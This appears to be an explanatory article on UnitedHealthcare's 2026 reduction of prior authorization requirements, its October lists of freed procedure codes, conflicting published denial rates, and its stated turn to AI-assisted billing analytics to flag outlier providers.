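# UnitedHealthcare's 2026 cut in prior authorization and its turn to AI billing analytics

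## How health insurers check care before and after treatment

Under prior authorization, an insurer pays for a service only if it approved the service before the patient received it. For example, a doctor who wants to order a heart scan first sends the insurer a request, which the insurer approves or refuses. Insurers can also check care afterwards, when the bill arrives or once they have paid it. In American health insurance, the bill is called a claim, and the doctor, therapist, clinic, laboratory or hospital that sends it is called a provider.

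UnitedHealthcare, the largest US health insurer according to CBS News's *UnitedHealthcare to cut prior authorization for 30% of services*, said in May 2026 that it would drop prior authorization for 30% of the services that still needed it. Its chief executive said AI-backed data analysis would instead help find doctors whose billing looks unusual. This moves some of the checking from before treatment to after it, which changes who loses when the insurer refuses. Refusing a request before treatment can leave a patient without a test, while refusing a claim afterward usually leaves the provider unpaid and sometimes leaves the patient with a bill.

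### UnitedHealthcare and its parent company

UnitedHealth Group has two businesses, UnitedHealthcare and Optum, which sells health services and technology. The group's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the US securities regulator, divides Optum into three parts. Optum Health treats patients, Optum Rx manages prescription drugs, and Optum Insight sells data analysis, software and consulting. Optum Insight works for both the hospitals and doctors who send claims and the health plans that pay them. Its products for health plans include a "payment integrity portfolio", the industry's term for tools that check whether claims are correct. At the end of 2025, Optum Insight expected $31.1 billion in future revenue from its contracts, of which $12.9 billion was expected to come from affiliated companies within the group.

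UnitedHealthcare had 48.5 million members in mid-2026, according to *UnitedHealth posts $5.5B profit in Q2*, from the trade news publisher Becker's. About 29.9 million had commercial coverage. Most people get this kind through an employer, but it also includes individual exchange plans, which people buy on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. Another 7.6 million were in Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run, and 6.8 million were in Medicaid, the state and federal program for people with low incomes. Nearly all the rest had policies that supplement Original Medicare, which the government runs. Prior authorization rules differ among these plan types, so a test that needs approval under one may not need it under another.

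Many employers pay their workers' claims themselves and hire UnitedHealthcare to run the plan for a fee. This arrangement covered 21.5 million of UnitedHealthcare's 29.7 million commercial members at the end of 2025, according to *UnitedHealth's 2025 profit dips to $12.1B*, also from Becker's. UnitedHealthcare itself pays for the care of the other 8.2 million. Employers that pay their own claims have a stake in whether the checks work, because they keep the money when UnitedHealthcare refuses to cover a test.

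### An echocardiogram that needs approval

Suppose a woman with a commercial plan becomes short of breath on the stairs, and her doctor wants an echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart. The insurer's check depends first on the procedure code, the standard code that names a service on a request or a claim. The two sets are CPT codes, which mostly name what doctors and laboratories do, and HCPCS codes, which add things like equipment and supplies. The codes are narrowly defined. In UnitedHealthcare's *CPT codes no longer requiring prior authorization* (2026), code 11402 is for removing a benign skin growth 1.1 to 2.0 centimeters across from the trunk, arm or leg, and 11403 is for the same operation on a growth of 2.1 to 3.0 centimeters. E0265 is for a type of electric hospital bed.

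Insurers write their approval rules code by code, so one kind of echocardiogram can need approval when another doesn't. In its rules for commercial plans, UnitedHealthcare (2023) required approval for the ordinary test (codes 93306 to 93308) and for the stress echocardiogram (93350 and 93351), which shows how the heart copes with exertion. UnitedHealthcare then announced in *Removal of prior authorizations for radiology and cardiology procedures* (2025) that certain echocardiograms would need no approval from January 1, 2026, four months before the better-known announcement in May. The stress test stayed on the list in UnitedHealthcare's *Cardiology prior authorization program* (2025), dated November 2025, so a doctor who orders one under those rules still needs approval.

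The doctor's office has to contact UnitedHealthcare, online or by phone, before it schedules the test. If nobody does and a clinic performs the test anyway, UnitedHealthcare may refuse the clinic's claim even if the patient needed the test. This is called an administrative denial, and the clinic may not bill the patient for the test. Because the clinic can lose money when someone else fails to make the request, the rules also make it responsible for confirming that UnitedHealthcare has made a decision before it goes ahead. For a stress echocardiogram, the separate fee for the physician who interprets the images is exempt from this kind of denial. Members of Options PPO plans have to request approval themselves, except in Colorado.

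Tests in emergency rooms, urgent care centers and hospital wards need no approval. For an urgent outpatient test, the doctor can request approval by phone, and UnitedHealthcare promises an answer within three hours of receiving all the information it needs. Outside business hours, the provider can do the urgent test first and then has two business days to request approval.

For our patient, whose case is not an emergency, the office has to gather records. UnitedHealthcare may ask for the procedure code, the diagnosis, her symptoms and their severity and duration, the treatments she has tried, the dates of earlier scans, and any consultation reports. The insurer hasn't refused anything yet, but the practice is paying staff to gather these records while the patient waits.

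If the patient's plan covers only medically necessary services, a board-certified cardiologist working for the insurer then reviews the request. The cardiologist compares her case with clinical guidelines to decide whether the test meets the insurer's standard of medical necessity, meaning that it suits her condition and should be covered. If the cardiologist approves the request, her doctor receives an authorization number, which is valid for one test on one date within 45 days. The number does not guarantee payment, which still depends on her benefits and the provider's contract.

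If UnitedHealthcare refuses the request, it sends the patient and the doctor a denial notice that explains how to appeal. The doctor can also ask to discuss the case with a reviewing physician, before or after the denial. If neither the appeal nor the discussion succeeds, the patient most likely goes without the test. If a clinic performs the test anyway, UnitedHealthcare will probably refuse the whole claim for lack of medical necessity, this time including the fee for reading the images. The cardiology rules do not specify whether the clinic can then bill the patient. Contracts between insurers and providers commonly allow it if the patient agreed in writing beforehand to pay for a test that the insurer had refused.

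### The same test without approval

UnitedHealthcare no longer requires prior approval for ordinary echocardiograms. The doctor orders the test and the clinic performs it, perhaps the same day. The insurer cannot refuse it in advance, and at this stage the patient owes at most her usual share of the cost.

The clinic then sends a claim with the procedure code, the diagnosis code, the date and its own identity. UnitedHealthcare has published little about its own analytics, so the steps described here are how insurers generally handle claims. Software first applies a set of rules to check, for instance, whether the patient was a member on that date, whether the plan covers the code, and whether the clinic has already billed for the same test. Most claims pass, and the insurer pays them. The insurer can hold others for a prepayment review, which happens after treatment but before payment, and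 ask the clinic for the medical record.

Cigna, a rival insurer, has the kind of rule that software could apply at this point. Its *Medical Coverage Policy* on ordinary echocardiograms limits coverage to two in any twelve months, with exceptions for particular diagnoses. A computer can apply most of that rule by counting codes and looking up the diagnosis, but it can count a third test only after the test has been done. If the insurer refuses the claim, the clinic usually absorbs the loss, though the patient may be billed if her plan treats the test as not covered.

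In a post-payment audit, the insurer reviews claims it has already paid and can demand the money back if the records do not support them. The demand may come long after the clinic has spent the money. By then the patient has had her test, and she may never hear of the dispute. Insurers can use billing analytics to choose whom to audit. This software searches claims for patterns, such as a provider who bills for a service far more often than similar providers do.

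The two kinds of check also use different information. A reviewer considering a request can read how severe the breathlessness is and what the doctor has already tried. A claim reduces all of that to a few codes, and the insurer learns the rest only if it asks for the medical record. But a claim also lists what the provider says it did, which a request can't include because it is made before treatment.

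An insurer can still refuse to pay for a test that no longer needs prior authorization. When UnitedHealthcare stopped requiring approval for certain echocardiograms, it announced no change in what its plans cover. An insurer that pays only for medically necessary care can wait until after a test to decide whether it was necessary. A refusal then hurts the provider more, and the patient less, than a refusal beforehand.

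### Why insurers check, and what doctors and patients object to

Insurers cite cost, safety and fraud prevention as reasons for checking care. In the summer of 2026, Tim Noel, UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, said that medical costs for commercial members were rising at a rate "modestly above 11%", Becker's reported. Noel blamed the arbitration of disputed bills under the federal No Surprises Act and higher "coding intensity", which means that providers bill with more codes or better-paid ones. Both have more to do with what a provider charges than with whether a patient needed the care. Prior authorization probably does little to control either, which helps explain why an insurer under cost pressure might take more interest in claims.

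The safety argument for prior authorization is stronger for some procedures than for others. UnitedHealthcare's *Streamlining the prior authorization process for a better health care experience* calls approval a checkpoint to make sure that a service is safe, medically appropriate and cost-effective. An ordinary echocardiogram does the patient almost no direct harm, but the cardiology program also covers diagnostic catheterization, in which a doctor threads a tube through a blood vessel to the heart. An unnecessary catheterization carries a real risk of injury, which an audit after treatment comes too late to prevent, even if it recovers the fee.

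Checks after treatment are better than prior authorization at catching fraud. A dishonest clinic can get approval for a test and then bill for it without performing it. An insurer is unlikely to catch this unless it checks the claim, and probably the records behind it.

Doctors complain most about delay and paperwork. In the American Medical Association's *AMA survey*, 1,000 practicing physicians reported an average of 40 prior authorizations a week, which took them and their staff 13 hours. Ninety-five percent said the process delays necessary care. Seventy-five percent rated the burden from UnitedHealthcare "high" or "extremely high", the largest share for any of the six insurers named. The exact numbers deserve some caution because they are doctors' own estimates and the association campaigns against prior authorization.

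Patients have a similar complaint. Managed Healthcare Executive's *FAQ* (2026) cites a February 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy research organization, in which 32% of insured adults called prior authorization a major burden. It was the difficulty people named most often in navigating the health system.

UnitedHealthcare (2026) gave quite different figures in its May announcement, saying that it approves about 92% of requests, and in less than 24 hours on average. These figures need not contradict what the doctors reported, because the survey covered all insurers, some requests can take much longer than the average, and the average presumably excludes the time a practice spends assembling records before it sends them.

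Such a high approval rate makes it unclear what the checking achieves. Larry Levitt, an executive vice president at KFF, told Managed Healthcare Executive that insurers' willingness to cut back suggests "these denials may not be saving much money in the end". He may well be right, though approval rules also have effects beyond denials.

### The requests that nobody makes

In a hypothetical town, doctors would order 100 echocardiograms a month if they didn't need approval. When the insurer introduces prior authorization, they decide not to request 25 of them. The insurer approves 69 of the 75 requests it receives (92%) and refuses only six. The town now has 31 fewer echocardiograms a month, but the insurer's approval statistics leave out the 25 that doctors never requested.

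Those 25 tests are the deterrence effect, meaning care or billing that never happens because people expect a check. The number is invented for this example; only the approval rate is UnitedHealthcare's. If the insurer dropped the rule, someone who looked only at the refusals would expect six more tests a month, a rise of about 9%. But if the doctors went back to their old habits, the rise would be 31 tests, or 45%.

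AHIP (2026), the insurers' trade association, says that plans consider approval rates, past claims, trends in use and clinical guidelines when choosing which prior authorization rules to drop. A high approval rate is weak evidence that a rule has no effect. It could mean that doctors were already ordering sensibly, or that the rule had discouraged most of the orders a reviewer would refuse.

The size of the effect also doesn't show whether it is good. Some of the 25 patients had no medical need for the test, and skipping it saved money without harming their health. Others may have needed it but had a doctor who could not spare an hour for the paperwork. The American Medical Association's survey doesn't measure how often this happens. In it, 79% of physicians said that patients abandon treatment because of trouble with authorization, but that is the share of doctors who have seen it happen,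 not the share of patients who give up, and it leaves out the requests that doctors never sent. In the same survey, 88% of physicians said that prior authorization increases the use of care overall, for example through extra office visits or a first treatment that did not work. If they are right, deterrence may not save money, because some of the 31 missing echocardiograms lead to other bills.

Checks after treatment can also deter clinics from ordering or billing too freely. A clinic that expects an audit may order fewer echocardiograms or bill for them more carefully. But a request form takes up a doctor's time on every order, while an audit may never happen, so its effect depends on how likely doctors think it is and how much money they would have to return.

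## The May 2026 announcement and what its percentages mean

In a press release on May 5, 2026, UnitedHealthcare promised to drop prior authorization by the end of the year for 30% of the services that required it. The cut would cover some outpatient surgeries, diagnostic tests such as echocardiograms, outpatient therapies and chiropractic care. The company left the details for later. *UnitedHealthcare cuts prior authorization from 1,700 codes* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reported that the list that followed for October included about 1,700 codes.

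The company reported an approval rate of around 92% and said that only 2% of its medical services need prior authorization. Tim Noel, the chief executive, still called prior authorization "an essential safeguard".

UnitedHealthcare did not mention AI in the press release. Noel discussed it in an interview with The Wall Street Journal, which published an article by Anna Wilde Mathews the same day as the release.

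### What Noel said about AI

The insurer told the Journal that it would use AI-assisted technology to reduce the need for approvals, according to a summary by KFF Health News (2026). According to Quartz (2026), Noel said data analysis lets the company flag outliers, providers whose figures are far from those of a comparison group, and raise its concerns with them one-on-one. He said this reduces the need to make every provider ask permission for a whole category of procedures. Noel hoped patients and providers would find this "a lot less abrasive". He also said the company does not use AI to make decisions to deny care.

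Suppose 100 clinics order echocardiograms, and three of them each order five times as many as any of the others. Prior authorization requires all 100 to send requests, while under the approach Noel described, the company would contact the three. Quartz did not report how unusual a clinic's ordering must be before the company contacts it, or whether the company would audit a clinic that did not change its ordering.

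Noel's statement about denials is narrower than it may sound, because an insurer can still deny the claim for a test after the patient has had it, when it is too late to deny the care itself. ConsumerAffairs' *UnitedHealthcare pledges to reduce some prior authorization requirements* reported a different assurance, that AI would not deny claims "automatically", which would still allow software to recommend a refusal for an employee to confirm. ConsumerAffairs quoted nobody on this point, so Quartz's version, which names Noel, is safer to rely on.

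UnitedHealthcare had given similar assurances before. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote in a letter to Noel that the company had consistently denied using AI to make final decisions about patient care (Blumenthal, 2025). A lawsuit concerns whether it has used AI that way.

### Thirty percent of what?

The company has described the cut in several ways. In the press release, it referred to 30% of services, 30% of requirements, and "an additional 30% of remaining prior authorizations". On its web page about business changes, UnitedHealth Group promised to eliminate 30% of "current prior authorization volume". The Journal reported that the number of reviews would fall by nearly a third.

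A cut in services or requirements most naturally means a shorter list of codes, while a cut in volume means doctors send fewer requests. Suppose an insurer requires approval for two codes, a common scan with 900 requests a year and a rare operation with 100. Dropping either code halves the list, but dropping the scan removes 90% of the reviews and dropping the operation removes 10%.

In 2025, UnitedHealthcare stopped requiring approval for home health services, a single category that accounted for nearly 10% of its total prior authorization volume, according to UnitedHealth Group.

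The company probably meant volume, since both its web page and the Journal's report suggest this. Volume is also the more useful measure for doctors, because their time goes to handling requests, however long the list is. Outsiders can't check the 30% from the announcement because it doesn't give the number of requests before or after the cut.

The words "additional" and "remaining" affect the size of the total cut. In April, Dan Kueter, who runs UnitedHealthcare's employer and individual business, said the company had already cut commercial requirements by 20% and was aiming for another 30%, according to Becker's *Physicians aren't buying payers' prior auth promise*. If the second cut applies to what remained after the first, 100 requirements become 80 and then 56. The second cut then removes only 24 of the original 100, for a total reduction of 44%. Kueter's remark also suggests that at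 least part of the May promise was already planned.

Some news reports made the cut sound far larger. Reuters (2026) began its story by reporting that UnitedHealth would end approval requirements for "30% of healthcare services". That cannot be right if only 2% of services needed approval before the cut.

UnitedHealthcare also cannot make all of these cuts alone. Employers that pay their workers' claims themselves decide which services need approval, according to *Prior authorization made clear*, UnitedHealthcare's page for employer plans. State agencies set the rules for Medicaid. The press release did not break down the 30% by type of plan, so patients could not tell from it how much would change under their own plan.

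### What the cut does to a million services

Suppose UnitedHealthcare's members receive 1,000,000 services, and 2% of those services, or 20,000, need prior authorization. Cutting those reviews by 30% would remove 6,000 of them, equal to 0.6% of all services.

The effect on refusals depends on which codes the company drops. With a 92% approval rate, it refuses 1,600 of the 20,000 requests. If it refused requests for the dropped codes at the same 8% rate, the cut removes 480 refusals. If it refused only 1% of those requests, the cut removes 60.

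| | Before the cut | After, if it had refused 8% of the dropped requests | After, if it had refused 1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Services that need approval | 20,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Refusals | 1,600 | 1,120 | 1,540 |
| Approval rate | 92% | 92% | 89% |

The 1% is hypothetical, but the true figure could well be low. UnitedHealthcare says on its Medicare Advantage page that it has previously dropped requirements for services that were "almost always approved". If the figure is low, doctors would submit almost a third fewer requests to the company, but patients would face nearly as many refusals as before.

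As the last row of the table implies, if UnitedHealthcare drops mostly easy requests, its approval rate will fall even if it treats the remaining requests exactly as before. A lower approval rate in 2027 would therefore not by itself show that the company had become stricter.

In its press release, UnitedHealthcare called the 2% a share of services, but the main page of its *Prior authorization made clear* gives it as a share of claims, and one claim can include several services. The share also varies by plan, from 1.1% of claims in Medicaid, according to UnitedHealthcare's page for that program, to 2.5% in Medicare Advantage. The company says it often requires approval when a procedure could be very expensive, so the 2% probably accounts for a good deal more than 2% of spending.

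### Why the published refusal rates differ

A federal rule required insurers to post their 2025 approval rates for several kinds of plan by March 31, 2026. UnitedHealthcare did so and also published figures based on its own narrower definition. The "around 92%" in the press release matches the 91.7% approval rate under that narrower definition.

In August, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compared the federally required reports of the largest insurers. The insurers denied an average of 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests in Medicare Advantage, 14% in Medicaid and 18% in the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. UnitedHealth's denial rate was above average in two of the three.

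| Type of plan | Refused, by UnitedHealthcare's own count | Refused by UnitedHealth, in KFF's analysis |
|---|---:|---:|
| Medicare Advantage | 4.6% | 17% |
| Medicaid | 8.5% | 11% |
| Affordable Care Act marketplace | 19.7% | 21% |
| Employer and individual | 11.5% | no figure |

The two counts are fairly close for Medicaid and the marketplaces. For Medicare Advantage, KFF's figure is almost four times as high.

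The two counts include different requests, which explains part of the gap. UnitedHealthcare leaves out requests that go through a different approval process and those it approves only in part. The federal reports include requests that other companies handle on its behalf and requests for post-acute care, such as a stay in a nursing facility after leaving the hospital. Medicare Advantage insurers deny post-acute requests far more often than other requests, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). If UnitedHealthcare's count leaves out many of these, that could explain much of the gap.

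KFF's method of averaging may explain some of the rest, because it weighted each Medicare Advantage contract by its number of members, not requests. Suppose an insurer has two contracts with equal membership, and refuses 5% of 9,000 requests under one and 25% of 1,000 under the other. KFF's method gives an average of 15%, although the insurer refused 7% of all requests. KFF also left urgent requests, which UnitedHealth refused less often, out of these figures.

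UnitedHealthcare says both sets of data are accurate and serve different purposes. That may be true, but the company put the more flattering set in its press release. The 95.4% approval rate for Medicare Advantage is probably a poor guide for an older patient waiting to move from a hospital to a nursing facility.

UnitedHealth's 17% denial rate was the highest among the six Medicare Advantage insurers KFF examined. The company says it also has fewer approval requirements in Medicare Advantage than any other insurer, which may help explain the rate. An insurer that requires approval only for doubtful services will deny a larger share of requests than one that reviews everything. KFF found earlier that insurers with more requests per member denied a smaller share of them, so the number of denials per member was similar.

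National averages can hide large differences even within one program. UnitedHealthcare (2026) reported refusing 20.9% of 106,429 Medicaid requests in one Arizona plan in 2025, and 4.6% of 97,702 in its Kansas plan. The company says that such differences may come from the size of the plans or the people they cover, but size cannot explain this one because the two plans handled similar numbers of requests.

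Few people in Arizona appealed. The company refused 22,265 requests there and reversed 258 of those decisions on appeal, which it gives as 91.5% of appeals. That works out to about 280 appeals, or little more than 1% of refusals. The share of all refusals that were mistakes is unknown, because nobody tested the 99% that weren't appealed. The reversal rate is probably a poor estimate of it, since doctors probably appeal their strongest cases and some appeals succeed once the doctor supplies a missing document. UnitedHealth's own review, published in November, covered how the company writes its medical policies but not how staff apply them, according to *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026).

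Employer plans are even harder to check. The federal rule does not cover them, and KFF notes that no public data exist for plans in which private employers pay the claims.

### Do the cuts show that refusals save little?

The arithmetic somewhat supports Larry Levitt's view that insurers would not cut prior authorization so willingly if refusals saved them much money. Suppose each of the 6,000 dropped reviews costs the insurer $20 in staff time, and each refusal saves it a $500 test. At a 1% refusal rate, the insurer spends $120,000 on reviews to avoid $30,000 of tests, so dropping the rule saves it $90,000.

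That calculation leaves out the tests that doctors never request because of the rule. At $500 each, 180 such tests would make up the $90,000, so the rule saves money overall if it deters more than about 3% of orders. If it deters a quarter of them, as in the invented town with its 100 echocardiograms, the 6,000 requests would otherwise have been 8,000, and the missing 2,000 tests save $1 million. All of these prices are invented, and a missing test can lead to other costs later.

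Insurers hope to prevent more care than they refuse. At a KFF (2024) event, Troyen Brennan, a former chief medical officer of CVS Health, said the goal of prior authorization is to reduce ineffective care, which estimates put at 15% to 30% of American health care. In the example of a million services, UnitedHealthcare refuses 1,600, or 0.16%. If prior authorization reduces ineffective care by much, it must do so mainly in ways other than refusals.

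Steering is one of them. *A review on the role of prior authorization in healthcare* (2024) describes how an insurer may require a patient with back pain to try physical therapy before surgery. UnitedHealthcare also uses reviews to move operations from hospitals to cheaper surgical centers. If the doctor agrees to the change and the insurer then approves the request, the insurer saves money without denying a request.

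Levitt's argument also depends on the insurer paying for the extra care, but employers pay for it in most of UnitedHealthcare's commercial business. The company could save the cost of the reviews while an employer paid for any additional tests, though the employer could object or keep the prior authorization requirement. The argument is stronger for Medicare Advantage and for the commercial plans in which UnitedHealthcare pays claims with its own money.

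The company had other reasons to cut. The public was angry at health insurers, and CBS News noted in its report on the announcement that a gunman had killed Brian Thompson, Noel's predecessor, in December 2024. The Trump administration had pressed insurers to change, as the Washington Examiner's *UnitedHealthcare to eliminate prior authorization requirement for 30% of services* (2026) noted, and the industry had made a joint pledge in 2025. States were acting too. Massachusetts has banned approval requirements for many in-network services, including physical therapy, according to KFF. An insurer might give up a requirement that saves money if it expects a government to abolish it anyway.

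The pressure continued in July, when the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to Noel about refusals in Medicare Advantage. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *UnitedHealthcare pledges fewer coverage changes, faster doctor payments in 2027*, reports that Noel made further promises for 2027 in December, including faster payments to doctors and fewer coverage changes, as the company tried to repair its relations with clinicians.

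So Levitt may well be right about the refusals themselves, at least for services that the company almost always approved. The cuts are much weaker evidence that the requirements saved little overall. Noel's plan to watch for outliers is slight evidence against that, because a company that expected no change in doctors' behavior would have less reason to watch them more closely. But it might want the software anyway, to control what providers charge. In June, according to Becker's, Noel said that providers' own AI billing tools were raising the cost of each visit.

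### How doctors and hospitals reacted

Many doctors were unimpressed. In Becker's *Prior auth relief or window dressing*, four surgeons said the cut did little to fix a broken system. About a week after the announcement, the American Medical Association released a survey in which only one in three physicians expected the insurers' joint pledge to make a meaningful difference, according to KFF Health News. Bobby Mukkamala, the association's president, said that doctors' trust in voluntary pledges in general was "deeply eroded after years of unfulfilled promises".

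The American Hospital Association (2025) had responded more warmly, thanking federal officials for helping to bring about the industry's pledge. By May 2026, however, hospital and doctor groups reported only a modest effect on their paperwork, according to Quartz, which cited the Journal. The insurers' trade groups reported an 11% reduction in prior authorizations by then.

Even a full 30% cut by UnitedHealthcare might feel small in a doctor's office. If a quarter of the average physician's 40 weekly requests go to UnitedHealthcare, the cut removes three requests and saves about one of the 13 hours that all 40 take. The saving could be even smaller, because the company already approves nearly half of the requests it receives instantly, and those may be the ones it stops requiring.

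## The October 2026 list of procedures freed from approval

In a notice to providers, *Spend less time on approvals and more time with patients* (2026), UnitedHealthcare promised to drop 30% of its prior authorization requirements on October 1, 2026. On September 1, it published the codes for the procedures it would stop reviewing in advance, with separate lists for different kinds of plan. News reports put the total at about 1,700 codes.

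Healthcare Dive reported that the list included more than 800 procedure codes for commercial plans and about 940 for individual exchange plans. About 120 were for Medicare Advantage, including its dual special needs plans, which serve people who have both Medicare and Medicaid. Oxford, a UnitedHealthcare brand whose customers are mostly in New York, New Jersey and Connecticut, dropped approval for 1,400 codes. In Medicaid, the number ranged from three in Washington, D.C., to more than 600 in Texas.

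Eric Hausman, a company spokesman, told Healthcare Dive that the insurer had focused on services with proven clinical benefits and consistently high approval rates. If approval rates were already high, the cut will prevent few denials.

### What UnitedHealthcare freed and what it still reviews

The commercial list is mostly routine outpatient procedures. The Becker's Payer Issues article *UnitedHealthcare to drop prior authorization requirements for 1,700 services* mentions colonoscopies, biopsies, joint injections, hernia repairs, fracture treatments and many genetic tests. The list also includes ear tubes, repairs of detached retinas and long recordings of brain activity. More than 80 of its roughly 810 codes are for artificial limbs and their parts, including a wooden socket for a lower leg.

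The Medicare Advantage list is much shorter. It includes elbow replacements, some hysterectomies, speech therapy, chiropractic adjustments of the spine, and equipment such as patient lifts.

For Medicaid, UnitedHealthcare published lists for 16 states and Washington, D.C. Becker's Spine Review's *UnitedHealthcare drops prior authorization for select orthopedic procedures* highlights spine and elbow operations, many of which recur from state to state. Some lists are much broader. The Texas list also includes colonoscopies and hernia repairs, and North Carolina's includes many operations on broken bones and eyes. The Washington, D.C., list has three codes, two for acupuncture with an electric current and one for a heating pad.

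Healthcare Dive also mentions physical and occupational therapy. The usual codes for these are not on the commercial, Medicaid or Medicare Advantage lists, so the therapies presumably come from the exchange or Oxford lists.

Echocardiograms are missing from the same three lists, so the October 1 change did not affect the woman who became short of breath on the stairs. UnitedHealthcare had named echocardiograms in May as an example of what it would free from approval. It had already freed some of them in January, which probably explains the omission.

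A code on the list can still need approval under a particular plan. UnitedHealthcare tells providers to keep checking its online tool for plan-specific exceptions, so an office may not have to submit a request but still has to spend time looking up the rule. The claim must also pass the payment rules that the insurer applies after treatment.

### Wendell Potter's objections

Wendell Potter ran communications at Cigna before he became a critic of the insurance industry. In *PR STUNT*, published on September 16, 2026, he argued that UnitedHealthcare's list looked longer than it was because it repeated codes and included many that providers rarely use. He also complained that the company had left out costly drugs and was adding new requirements on the same day.

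Potter found that the Medicare Advantage document prints about 70 codes twice, that the exchange list overlaps heavily with the commercial one, and that many codes recur across the states' Medicaid lists. He estimated that the lists contained only 800 to 1,000 different codes. He wrote that UnitedHealthcare should publish a list without the repeats if it had a different number.

He is right that the lists repeat codes. Code 22100, for removing part of a diseased bone in the neck, is on the commercial list, on most of the Medicaid lists and twice in the Medicare Advantage document. It appears four times under Texas because UnitedHealthcare printed the Texas list of 149 codes four times.

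| List | Number reported by Healthcare Dive | Codes as printed | Different codes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Commercial | more than 800 | about 810 | about 810 |
| Medicare Advantage and dual special needs | about 120 | 136 | 70 |
| Medicaid, Texas | more than 600 | 596 | 149 |
| Medicaid, North Carolina | no figure | about 780 | about 780 |
| Medicaid, Washington, D.C. | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The reported figure for Texas evidently counts some codes more than once. When each code is counted once, North Carolina has the longest Medicaid list, with about five times as many codes as Texas. Rhode Island's table seems to include Virginia's codes as well as its own, which may be why Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare to nix prior auth on 1,700 services on Oct. 1* lists Rhode Island, Texas and North Carolina as the places with the most codes.

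But Potter's estimate of the total is too low. Counting each code once across the commercial, Medicaid and Medicare Advantage lists gives roughly 1,250, and adding the exchange and Oxford lists can only raise that number. If Oxford's 1,400 codes include no duplicates, the total is at least 1,400, and 1,700 is quite plausible.

The headline figure of 1,700 cannot be the sum of all the lists, because the commercial, exchange, Medicare Advantage and Oxford lists total more than 3,200 codes even without Medicaid. It could have come from adding only the commercial and exchange lists, which gives about 1,750 but counts many codes twice. Healthcare Dive, Fierce Healthcare and Becker's all report 1,700 without explaining how it was calculated. A combined list from UnitedHealthcare, with each code printed once, would show how many separate codes there are.

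Some of the repetition is legitimate. If UnitedHealthcare drops the same code in Texas and Kansas, doctors in both states have one less request to make, so the company can reasonably count it as two requirements removed. But listing the code four times under Texas doesn't spare doctors there any more requests than listing it once.

### Rare procedures, costly drugs and new requirements

Potter gave no figures on how often providers use the codes, but parts of the lists support him. The UnitedHealthcare list for Medicare Advantage includes a hospital crib for children and two operations for choanal atresia, a birth defect that blocks the back of the nose and that surgeons often correct in infancy. Most people in Medicare are 65 or older, so few doctors will notice that these no longer need approval.

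However, colonoscopies and hernia repairs are among the most common procedures in the country, and therapists and chiropractors bill the same few codes repeatedly. A small part of each list probably accounts for most of the requests that doctors will no longer have to send. Potter also complained of a "large number" of catch-all codes for procedures without a specific code. The commercial and Medicare Advantage lists together have only two codes labeled "unlisted", so if there are many, they must be elsewhere.

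His complaint about drugs is better supported. Potter wrote that the lists largely omit specialty and injectable drugs, most cancer drug regimens, many implanted heart devices and GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. Most drugs that a clinic injects or infuses have HCPCS codes beginning with J, and the commercial, Medicaid and Medicare Advantage lists contain no J codes. For example, UnitedHealthcare freed the procedure for injecting drugs into the eye, but the drug itself has a separate code. If that drug still needs approval, the doctor still has to send a request.

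GLP-1 drugs are a less fair example. Patients usually get them from a pharmacy, so one would not expect them on a list of medical procedure codes. The commercial list also includes some heart device procedures, such as replacing certain defibrillators.

Potter concluded that UnitedHealthcare had kept the requirements that matter most to its profits. Hausman's account is compatible with this, since an insurer saves little by reviewing requests it nearly always approves. But the company may not have kept the remaining requirements only for the money. An unsuitable cancer drug can harm a patient as well as waste a lot of money, so even an insurer with no interest in profit might give it priority for review over an ordinary colonoscopy.

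According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare also began requiring approval on October 1 for certain genetic and molecular tests and for one code in cancer care. He didn't say how many tests were involved, so the net size of the cut is unclear. The company notice he cited appears to concern new CPT codes from the American Medical Association. If those codes name new tests, UnitedHealthcare was adding requirements for services that had none before, rather than restoring requirements it had just dropped.

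Such additions are not unusual. Around the start of 2026, UnitedHealthcare added several codes for leadless pacemakers, small devices that sit entirely inside the heart. From January 1, 2027, it will change coverage rules only twice a year and give providers 90 days' notice, Pifer Parduhn reports. If the same limits apply to prior authorization, doctors will at least be able to track more easily what has returned to the list.

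### Exemptions for children and rural providers

On May 29, UnitedHealthcare (2026) promised a larger cut for children. It would remove nearly two-thirds of the prior authorization requirements for members under 18 in its commercial and Medicaid plans by the end of the year. The affected services include some scans, sleep studies, routine outpatient tests and operations that the company consistently approves. It would also drop some reviews of where a child receives care, and waive approval for certain procedures at leading children's hospitals.

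Experimental treatments and specialty drugs for children would still need approval, as would any service for which government rules require it. UnitedHealthcare did not disclose what share of requests the exemption would remove, and it is not necessarily two-thirds. The company counts this cut toward the 30%, so adding the two would count it twice.

The exemption for rural providers depends on who treats the patient. On April 20, UnitedHealthcare said that by the fall it would exempt about 1,500 rural hospitals and their associated practitioners from most medical prior authorization in all plan types. The group includes all Critical Access Hospitals, which are small rural hospitals that Medicare pays under special rules. The company explained that paperwork strains the budgets and staff of rural providers more than those of others.

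The October lists should matter less to these hospitals, which no longer need approval for most services, listed or not. A patient there might get a stress echocardiogram without an approval request, while a city clinic still has to send a request and wait.

UnitedHealthcare promised to protect quality and safety at the rural hospitals through "ongoing reviews". This resembles the approach Noel described in May, but the company did not say what the reviews would examine, whether they would use AI, or whether a hospital could lose its exemption.

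Other providers can earn an exemption from most prior authorization through UnitedHealthcare's gold card program, which covers doctors whose requests the company consistently approves. The company named newly qualified providers on September 1, the same day it published the code lists, according to Healthcare Dive.

### Results since October 1

By early December, UnitedHealthcare had published no figures on how the use of care, spending or refusals had changed since the lists took effect. The refusal rates cited that autumn covered earlier requests. *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026) discussed a Bloomberg analysis of 2025 data, which found that UnitedHealth and four other large insurers refused more than 10% of standard requests in most of their Medicare, Medicaid and exchange plans.

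The company's earnings call on October 13 came too early to show the effect of dropping the requirements. Noel said on the call that commercial medical costs were still rising faster than the company had first expected (Casolo, 2026, *No Surprises Act arbitration awards near 6% of commercial medical spend*). If costs rise quickly in early 2027, the dropped requirements may therefore be only part of the reason.

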